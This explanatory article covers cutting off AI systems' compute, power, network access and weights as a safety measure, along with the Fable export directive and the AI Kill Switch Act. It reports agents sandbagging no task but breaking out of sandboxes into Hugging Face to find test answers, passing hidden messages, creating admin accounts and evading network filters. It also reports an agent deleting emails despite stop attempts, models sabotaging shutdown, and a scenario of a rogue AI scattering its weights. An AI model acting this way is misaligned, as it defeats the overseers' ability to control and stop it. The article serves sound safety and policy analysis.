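# Cutting off an AI system's compute and data as a safety or security measure

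## What an AI system needs to run, and what cutting it off means

An AI system is software that runs on physical machines in particular buildings. Those machines need electricity and cooling, somebody has to own or rent them, and most of what the system does for its users passes over a network. A party that controls one of these inputs can often slow or stop the system. Severing supply means stopping or limiting an AI system by removing an input it depends on, without relying on the system's cooperation. Proposals range from a power switch in a company's own data centre to the sabotage of another country's data centres.

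A modern AI system is built around a model, which is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that training produces from data. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Training and inference both use compute, or processing capacity. Most of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as data-centre GPUs.

An agent is a model joined to a program that can take actions such as running code, sending mail and spending money. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, rightly distinguishes the model from the program. When a user tells an agent to send an email, the model only writes a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a password or closing a connection stop it, no matter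 what the model writes.

### The inputs

Some of an AI system's inputs are stocks, which stay usable once somebody holds them, and others are flows, which must keep arriving. How fast a cutoff works depends largely on which kind of input it blocks.

Electricity is the clearest example of a flow. A utility or an on-site generator supplies it, and a machine without it stops at once. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the draw of large AI data centres at tens to hundreds of megawatts per site, and lists cooling, water and optical links among their physical constraints. Losing cooling stops a machine slightly more slowly than losing power, since overheating chips first slow down and then switch off. Batteries and diesel tanks hold a small stock of energy, so the emergency shutdown in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) consists of unplugging a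 data centre from both its primary and its backup supply. This also stops any other computing in the building, which is collateral damage, meaning harm to people and services other than the target. To address this, the paper proposes housing AI chips apart from other important machines, or unplugging only certain chips or servers and having inspectors or cameras confirm it.

If a chip maker refuses further sales, the accelerators a buyer already has keep working, so the refusal limits the buyer's next, larger model. Taking away the chips in use stops the current system immediately. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call compute the main point of intervention for a halt on AI and describe production as concentrated in dozens of highly advanced factories. That concentration makes chip-making a chokepoint, a place in the supply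 of an input where one or a few actors can stop most of it.

Many AI companies rent their servers, so their access to the accelerators in them depends on the cloud operator continuing to provide it. The operator can close the account remotely. The customer's system then stops until the customer finds another operator willing to rent to it.

Network access is also a flow, supplied by an internet provider and by whoever runs the data centre's firewall. If it is cut off, a model on a local server keeps computing, but outside users cannot reach it. An agent on that server loses outbound network access, which is the ability to reach machines outside the environment it runs in. If the agent's program and its model run in different places, the agent stops, because the program cannot get answers from the model. A model too large for one server also needs the connection between servers inside the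 data centre for every word it produces.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account. A program can store a key for years, but the key stops working once the service that issued it revokes it. Revocation immediately ends the program's use of that service but leaves the model unchanged. Money can also be stored, and it pays for services the system needs continuously, such as servers. Freezing a bank account doesn't shut the servers down that day. They go off later, when a bill falls due and isn't paid. Barnett and colleagues propose strong identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance-work sites to keep a rogue AI (one outside the control of its developer and everyone else) from gathering resources.

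Weights are the clearest example of a stock, because the holder needs to receive them only once, from the developer or, for openly released models, from a download site. Losing one copy matters only if it was the last. Deleting the file does not stop a copy that a server has already loaded into memory.

A developer holds the training data it has already gathered but relies on websites, publishers, users and paid annotators for new material. Cutting off either the stored data or the new supply doesn't change finished models and can only make later ones worse. A running system also takes in data from users and outside services, such as prompts, search results, documents and sensor readings. Losing this data degrades the system immediately. A chatbot cut off from outside services can still answer from its weights, though with older information, while an agent set to watch a market can no longer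 do its task.

Timing therefore determines which inputs are worth cutting. Barnett and colleagues observe that once someone has trained a dangerous system, measures against training become much less relevant and a government would need to restrict inference. If a developer's finished model is already the problem, refusing the developer chips or data works too slowly to address it.

### Copying a model and running a model

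The gap between holding weights and using them is easy to put in numbers. Take a model of one trillion parameters, the individual learned numbers in the weights, and store each in one byte. The file is 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10¹² bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves 10¹⁰ bits every second, so the copy takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

a little over 13 minutes.

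That estimate assumes that the whole link is free and that the machines at both ends can keep up, but a defender can restrict how much of the link is available. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights, so that the size of the file makes it harder to steal. At 10 megabits per second, a thousandth of the speed, the same copy would take a little over nine days.

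Running the copy takes much more than a link. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, is a model of this size. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that it has one trillion parameters, of which only 32 billion are used to produce any one token (a word or piece of a word). The rest must still be in memory because the next token may use them. According to NVIDIA, a server with eight of its H200 accelerators has 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory and draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts. The weights would just fit, with little room for the text the model is working on. The deployment guide *Kimi K2 Instruct* from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists 16 H200s, or two such servers, which would draw at most about 20 kilowatts. That is a small deployment; the one LMSYS describes, intended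 for large-scale service, used 128 H200s.

Twenty kilowatts is far more than a household socket can deliver, so a copy running in somebody's garage might show up on the electricity meter. At a 100-megawatt data centre, the same load is about one part in five thousand and would be too small to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations.

The hardware requirement also changes over time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* lists eight H200s as the smallest installation for a later version of K2, which stores its weights in four bits (half a byte). In July 2026 AMD (2026) described running Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of about 1.56 terabytes, on eight MI355X accelerators. AMD sells those chips, and it presents the set-up as working but does not claim peak speed. Even so, K3 has nearly three times K2's parameters and runs on half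 as many accelerators as the one-byte version of K2 needs. K3's checkpoint would cross the 10-gigabit link in about 21 minutes.

Someone who takes a model needs bandwidth only briefly, to transfer the file, but needs scarce chips and steady power for as long as the copy runs. A defender who cuts off the chips and power stops the copy from running but does not delete the file.

### Where someone can stop a running agent

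Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent and names the party that typically controls each. He presents the list as a schematic, neither exhaustive nor a sequence to follow.

| Site | What a halt there does | Its limit | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Stops new output | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer (the firm using the agent) |
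| The program's server | Shuts down the machine running the program | Someone can start the program again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The compute hardware | Withholds access to processors | Export controls govern buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
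| The power supply | Cuts electricity to the equipment | The cut may corrupt logs; outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

Most of the limits in the table arise because several firms run different parts of the system, with the program and the model usually on different companies' servers. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, the model keeps answering everyone else who calls it. If the provider stops the model, the program may still be working through its last instructions. Perez adds in a note that an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 exposed another site, the shared software repository through which a group of agents passed messages.

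Halting the agent at any of these sites does not recall an email it has sent, reverse a payment it has made or restore a database record it has changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. According to the paper, an off switch works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Those conditions often hold for one model on known infrastructure, but they become doubtful when the activity runs across several organisations or when an essential service has come to depend on it.

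Perez's sites belong to a single deployment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, works on the scale of national and global infrastructure, and his question is what a rogue AI would need in order to survive and spread. He names five "survival dependencies":

- data centres
- networks
- autonomous robots
- production
- power generation and distribution

They are ordered roughly by how much collateral damage shutting each one down might cause. He argues that an advanced system would need all five to function at global scale, though some of them alone would be enough for it to survive in one locality or region. The robots and factories, which seem out of place beside Perez's table, are presumably included because chips wear out and cables break, and a system with no human helpers would need machines to replace them. Technicians do this work for today's systems,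 so for now the dependencies that matter are the data centres, the networks and the power.

Gruetzemacher allows that responders may not know which machines the system is using, in which case they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. His worry about collateral damage comes largely from this. He also expects that a contained system could come back. In his thought experiment, a rogue AI splits its weights among consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments seem to be relaxing their restrictions. He grants that a model scattered in this way might need excessive computation and suffer excessive delays. Even without such a scheme, cutting off compute or data stops only the running copy and leaves any stored copy intact.

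### Measures that resemble severing supply

People speak of "shutting down" an AI system when they mean several different things, and only some of them involve removing an input.

One way to stop an AI system is to ask it to stop. A stop command typed to an agent may be just more text for the model to process, in which case the result depends on how the model responds. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her emails anyway. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that repeated attempts to stop it remotely failed. Yue wrote in a post, which IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces, that she ran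 to her Mac mini because she could not stop the agent from her phone. She depended on the agent's compliance when using her phone, but not when she was at the machine.

Laboratory results support this, with some reservations. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above the user's messages. These trials used staged dilemmas. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios that Perez also cites, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the misbehaviours measured. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted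 its own files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. An instruction is therefore a poor stop mechanism, because an agent may ignore its owner or obey a stranger.

Withdrawing user access differs from cutting off a system's compute and data, because it removes the customers but leaves the system's inputs in place. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and redeployed Fable 5 globally on 1 July. The order did not take away Anthropic's chips or model weights, which is partly why the models could return so soon. For a customer who had built a product on either model, however, the effect was the same as a cutoff, because access to the model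 was one of the product's inputs.

A pause in development holds back work on an unfinished model. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and it paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The pause was partial, as Perez notes, and development continued. OpenAI also moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access. This was a small-scale way of cutting off supply, so one response can include both a pause and a cutoff.

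Deleting weights removes the stored model itself. In May 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Once every copy of a model is deleted, nobody can restart it without training it again. Deletion achieves very little if even one copy remains, since 13 minutes is enough time to make another.

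### Whose system it is

Cutting off an AI system's supplies can be compared to an old method of war, in which an army cuts its enemy's supply lines or surrounds a town so that the enemy can no longer fight, even if it has lost no battles. In this comparison, electricity and compute are the food and ammunition, and the isolated data centre is the town.

How much a party can cut off depends on its relation to the system. A company usually holds the credentials and weights for its own system and owns or leases the servers, so if it notices a problem, it can act at several of Perez's sites without anyone's permission. When the system belongs to a customer, a cloud operator can close the account and a model provider can stop answering requests, but they may not know what the customer is doing or where else the customer keeps copies. A rival state controls its own power, buildings and weights,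 but an outsider can refuse to sell it chips or can attack what it already has.

In the last situation, nobody controls the AI system, so someone first has to find the machines it runs on. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the search might begin, for example, by tracing the system's internet address to the hardware. If the system has stayed inside data centres, they consider the shutdown relatively straightforward technically. If it has spread to personal computers, they think tracking it down could be effectively impossible, and they leave open whether any technical means would shut it off.

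## OpenAI shuts down its own agents, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop its AI agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers from which the agents were not supposed to reach the internet, and left off some of the safeguards in its commercial products. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

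OpenAI took ten days from the alert that started the main response to shut down the last copy it reported finding, even though it had trained the models, controlled the machines they ran on and needed nobody's permission to stop them. The times and counts come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two AI-safety research organisations, investigated the incident independently, but they studied the agents' behaviour.

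### The first cutoff, 5 to 8 July

The agents in the sandboxes fetched the software packages they needed through Artifactory, a package-management program made by JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. From May onwards, agents in separate runs also used Artifactory to leave one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended. Perez mentions this shared repository as a further place to halt an agent. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the service down.

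According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. After finding that somebody had gained administrator control of the service, they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC the next morning. It blocked the paths the agents had misused, and new runs no longer received the credential that earlier runs had shared. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), explains that the rebuild also erased the agents' messages, but only as a side effect. Its timeline lists the rebuild and the credential revocation as complete by 8 July.

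OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents regained access to the internet shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt service had been up for less than two days.

This cutoff was fast, but it closed only the route and cancelled only the credentials that the responders knew about. The service stayed up and connected to the outside world because the tests needed packages from there. Agents then went back to the same test with the same reasons to look for a way out. Keeping the tests off until someone understood what the agents had been doing would have delayed research, and the people in charge did not yet see why they should accept the delay.

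In late May, an internal OpenAI team observed an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages between agents were, and that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It seems to have been technically able to end the run in June.

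### Two companies investigate one intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face investigated on its own and publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face replaced at least two of the stolen credentials during its response, so the old ones no longer worked.

A company can rotate its credentials without knowing who stole them, so Hugging Face could begin to contain the intrusion before anyone knew it came from test runs at another company. But it could not stop those runs. From 13 to 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own internal networks.

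OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the incident had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Nothing yet linked the alert to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account the agents had been using, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of the credentials. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

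Making the link took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure, but only about a day from OpenAI's alert. The alert was partly luck, because the agents triggered it through activity against OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its involvement only when Hugging Face traced the server name. Each company's evidence was much more informative when combined with the other's, and a phone call about the right subject on 17 July could have led them to the link three days earlier.

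### Stopping what was running

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, just over five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of machines that the company manages together.

| What OpenAI did | When | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Began stopping ExploitGym runs | 19 July, 17:37 UTC | 5 hours 34 minutes |
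| Terminated six pods, disabled 311 repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts | First hours of 20 July | About half a day |
| Denied outbound network access in the research environment | 20 July | A day and a half at most |
| Shut down workloads using the model family and locked its weights | By 23 July | About four days |
| Stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | 25 July | About six days |
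| Found and shut down a further checkpoint | 29 July | About ten days |

The measures of 20 July cut several inputs at once. Terminating the six pods, small units of running software that the models had created on a cluster, took away processing. The agents had exchanged messages through the 311 repositories in Artifactory. The models had also created the 22 administrator accounts, which were credentials.

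Deleting an account does little if the intruder can create another. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and started a full rebuild of the cluster and its database and storage. It made ExploitGym impossible to launch.

The network measures went much further than those of 5 July. At first OpenAI cut off outbound access for every workload in the research environment. It blocked access to Artifactory and then removed the service from that environment. Two weeks earlier, it had repaired the connection to Artifactory and put it back into use.

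All of this was quick because the agents were internal test runs, and the models directing them ran on machines OpenAI controlled. The agents had also spread to systems OpenAI did not control, including the outside storage account and a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Clearing the storage account required what OpenAI describes as a controlled process to preserve the files as evidence and remove them from public view. Outside systems could store the agents' files or relay their traffic, but responders could still stop the models at OpenAI. By contrast, investigators who take down a criminal network usually own none of its machines at the start.

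### Finding every copy

Locking away the weights took longer than stopping the runs. The main model behind the break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A developer saves many checkpoints while training such a model and may train other models from them, and researchers keep copies where they work. Stopping the model for good therefore meant finding all those files and everything still using them.

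By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the family's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives, the models built from it. Little should have been left to stop by then if the earlier reports were complete. The derivatives may plausibly account for the difference. Either way, the checkpoint that turned up on 29 July shows that the earlier reports had missed something.

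OpenAI describes that last checkpoint as "low-traffic", meaning it received few requests. A copy like this is easy to overlook, since hardly anyone would notice if it stopped. The surest way to find it is to have a complete record of where the weights are. OpenAI at least had full access to its own storage and could search it. An outside authority would have had to rely on the company's records or look for a small process among thousands.

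OpenAI moved the model's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. It did not announce that it had deleted the model. Keeping the checkpoints preserves the evidence and lets researchers study what went wrong. It also means OpenAI could run the model again, so the shutdown now depends on who can access that storage.

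Even then, locking away one model family would not have covered every model involved. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, had taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Another internal model, from the same family as the unreleased Astra, had attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI relied on removing these models' tools and network access, and on stricter conditions for restarting each kind of work.

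### What the shutdown cost

OpenAI reports no effect on its products or their availability. It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that the commercial version has safeguards that the test version lacked. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, using a test it built after the incident, but the result is a reason to treat the same weights differently in the two settings.

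OpenAI said in August that, immediately after the incident, it had paused inference with its frontier models (its most advanced ones) in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It said that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to frontier research.

A wider pause followed, with OpenAI suspending some of its training for two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August. The pause covered reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and test them with simulated attacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Smaller runs had resumed by then, but the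 largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI decided on each of these stops itself. The bill that followed the incident concerns whether a government should be able to order one.

### The thirty-minute rule

The slow part of OpenAI's response in July was noticing a problem and deciding to act on it, and its new procedures mostly address that. The company now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers any inference with tools.

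When a monitor flags worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI met both targets, a dangerous run would end about an hour after the monitor flagged it, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July.

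Under the new rule, staff are also expected to pause a run when they are unsure whether a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, they correctly traced the scanning to a test run and let the run continue. If that alert had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have had to show that it was a false alarm, not just identify the source, to keep the run going. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels when it published the rule, and the phrase "expected to pause" leaves room for a team with a costly run to argue against pausing.

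OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but the company had improved its monitors for exactly the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how they would perform in the next one. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI's monitors check tool actions as well, which a model must take to get anything done.

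OpenAI is building tools to halt every test of a given type across the company, and others that would end a test if the person on call does not answer. Its stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

### The September pause

An early test of automatic shutdown went badly. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filtering and questioned another company's chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, gives OpenAI's account. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post and sent the chatbot a trial question and then 18 more, so the immediate harm was slight. But OpenAI had justified the run on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

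The monitoring raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not then stop automatically as it was supposed to. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. That was faster than in July but five times as long as the 30-minute rule allows. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failed kill switch, although the manual stop worked. The confusion is more worrying, because people can be slower to act when they expect a safeguard to act for them.

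OpenAI permanently stopped training that model. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)", until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own defences again. When it restarted, it said it was resuming "internal inference", so the pause apparently did not affect customers using released models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days for the pause, counted from the day of the incident. Before the restart, OpenAI improved its shutdown systems and monitoring.

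The larger change is to the network. After July, OpenAI had reduced the connections out of its research environment but kept some for logging, measuring performance and checking logins. It then had its own agents attack these services. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents gained some limited form of internet access through weaknesses in almost every one. Artifactory had posed the same problem in early July.

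OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement as an "offline world" of stored web pages, where agents can practise browsing without touching a real site. Training can continue under this cutoff, so it disrupts OpenAI's work much less than a pause would. The cutoff suits training better than use, because customers buy agents to act on live websites. OpenAI intends to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" but has not explained what those safeguards would be.

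It is unclear how well the new barrier holds. In the same exercise, OpenAI's agents escaped the virtual machines meant to contain them and found a hidden way to communicate with each other. The company fixed the flaws and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes.

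## Government powers to stop a model or cut its electricity

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it ran them. A government that wants to stop a company's model usually has to order the company to do it, and in 2026 no American AI law gave any official the power to halt a running system. When the Trump administration wanted two Anthropic models withdrawn in June, it used export law.

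### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look useful for a cyberattack. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing and is a major investor in it, told administration officials that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

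Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that a government caller phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic let the deadline pass. The written directive came later, at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m., nine hours after the phone call.

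The directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have satisfied it. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The directive cut off access to the models but not to Anthropic's compute, and it did not bar American staff from using the models. Anthropic was therefore able to train and test a new classifier against Amazon's technique over the next two weeks.

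### The dispute over the directive

Anthropic complied but disputed the facts and the process. Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic had received only a spoken description of the technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and found that other public models could do the same work. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over such narrow bypasses, nearly all new releases would stop. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute set out a clear and fair process.

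The administration's complaint was that Anthropic had refused a reasonable request. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that officials turned to export law only after Anthropic declined to fix the flaw or pull the model.

The information made public since then mostly favours Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company then tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told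 Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with it. The government disclosed no specific finding of its own, so outsiders cannot check its side.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export and takes effect without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the framework at least plausible. Model weights are a technology, and under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. But ordinary users never receive the weights. They only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers.

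The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the letter Bloomberg published on 16 June, gives reasons to doubt that such an exchange is an export. Its best argument compares Fable with ordinary software. The rules treat showing a foreign national a program's source code as an export but exempt the compiled version, even though a patient engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source. A Fable user gets less than compiled code. Commerce could answer that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's replies, but that too is slow and partial extraction. The essay also points out that Commerce supported an order covering every foreign national by citing a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China.

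The House also seems to have doubted that existing export controls cover remote use of American technology, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to such use. Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. None of this delayed the withdrawal, because Anthropic complied with the directive within hours and argued against it afterwards.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, by Anthropic's figures, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its future models and a share of its compute for testing them.

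The government could also hold back a model informally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration before release. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company would find it hard to treat such a request as optional.

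### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would give the government explicit power to order a shutdown. The description below is based on the text Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

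The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, measured at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

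Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference. It also never mentions training, so it is unclear whether a company would need to be able to halt an unfinished model.

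CISA would also have to consider a graduated scheme, with milder measures for lesser risks. A company might slow a model's responses, reduce its compute, disable one capability, or move dependent operations to a backup system or an older version of the model. Reducing compute is the bill's closest measure to cutting off supply. With half its accelerators, a model can serve roughly half as many requests, so the damage slows while customers keep some service. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists reducing compute among the abilities companies would have to maintain, but the bill only requires CISA to consider making it mandatory. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

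The power to issue an emergency order would lie with the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
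- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights

Most of these incidents involve no injury or loss, so an order could come before any serious harm. But it would have to follow an incident, however strong the warning signs.

The company would carry out the order itself, without giving the department direct access to its servers. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable, confirm compliance, and submit to an audit or inspection. It would also have to preserve the weights and operating records so that someone could restart the system later, as with the checkpoints OpenAI kept in July.

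A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, which is surprising after June's improvised negotiations over Fable's return.

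Fines can reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million annual revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days. The largest developers could afford the fines for much longer.

### Would it have applied in June and July?

The bill's text does not fit either of the summer's incidents well, though the sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as an answer to both.

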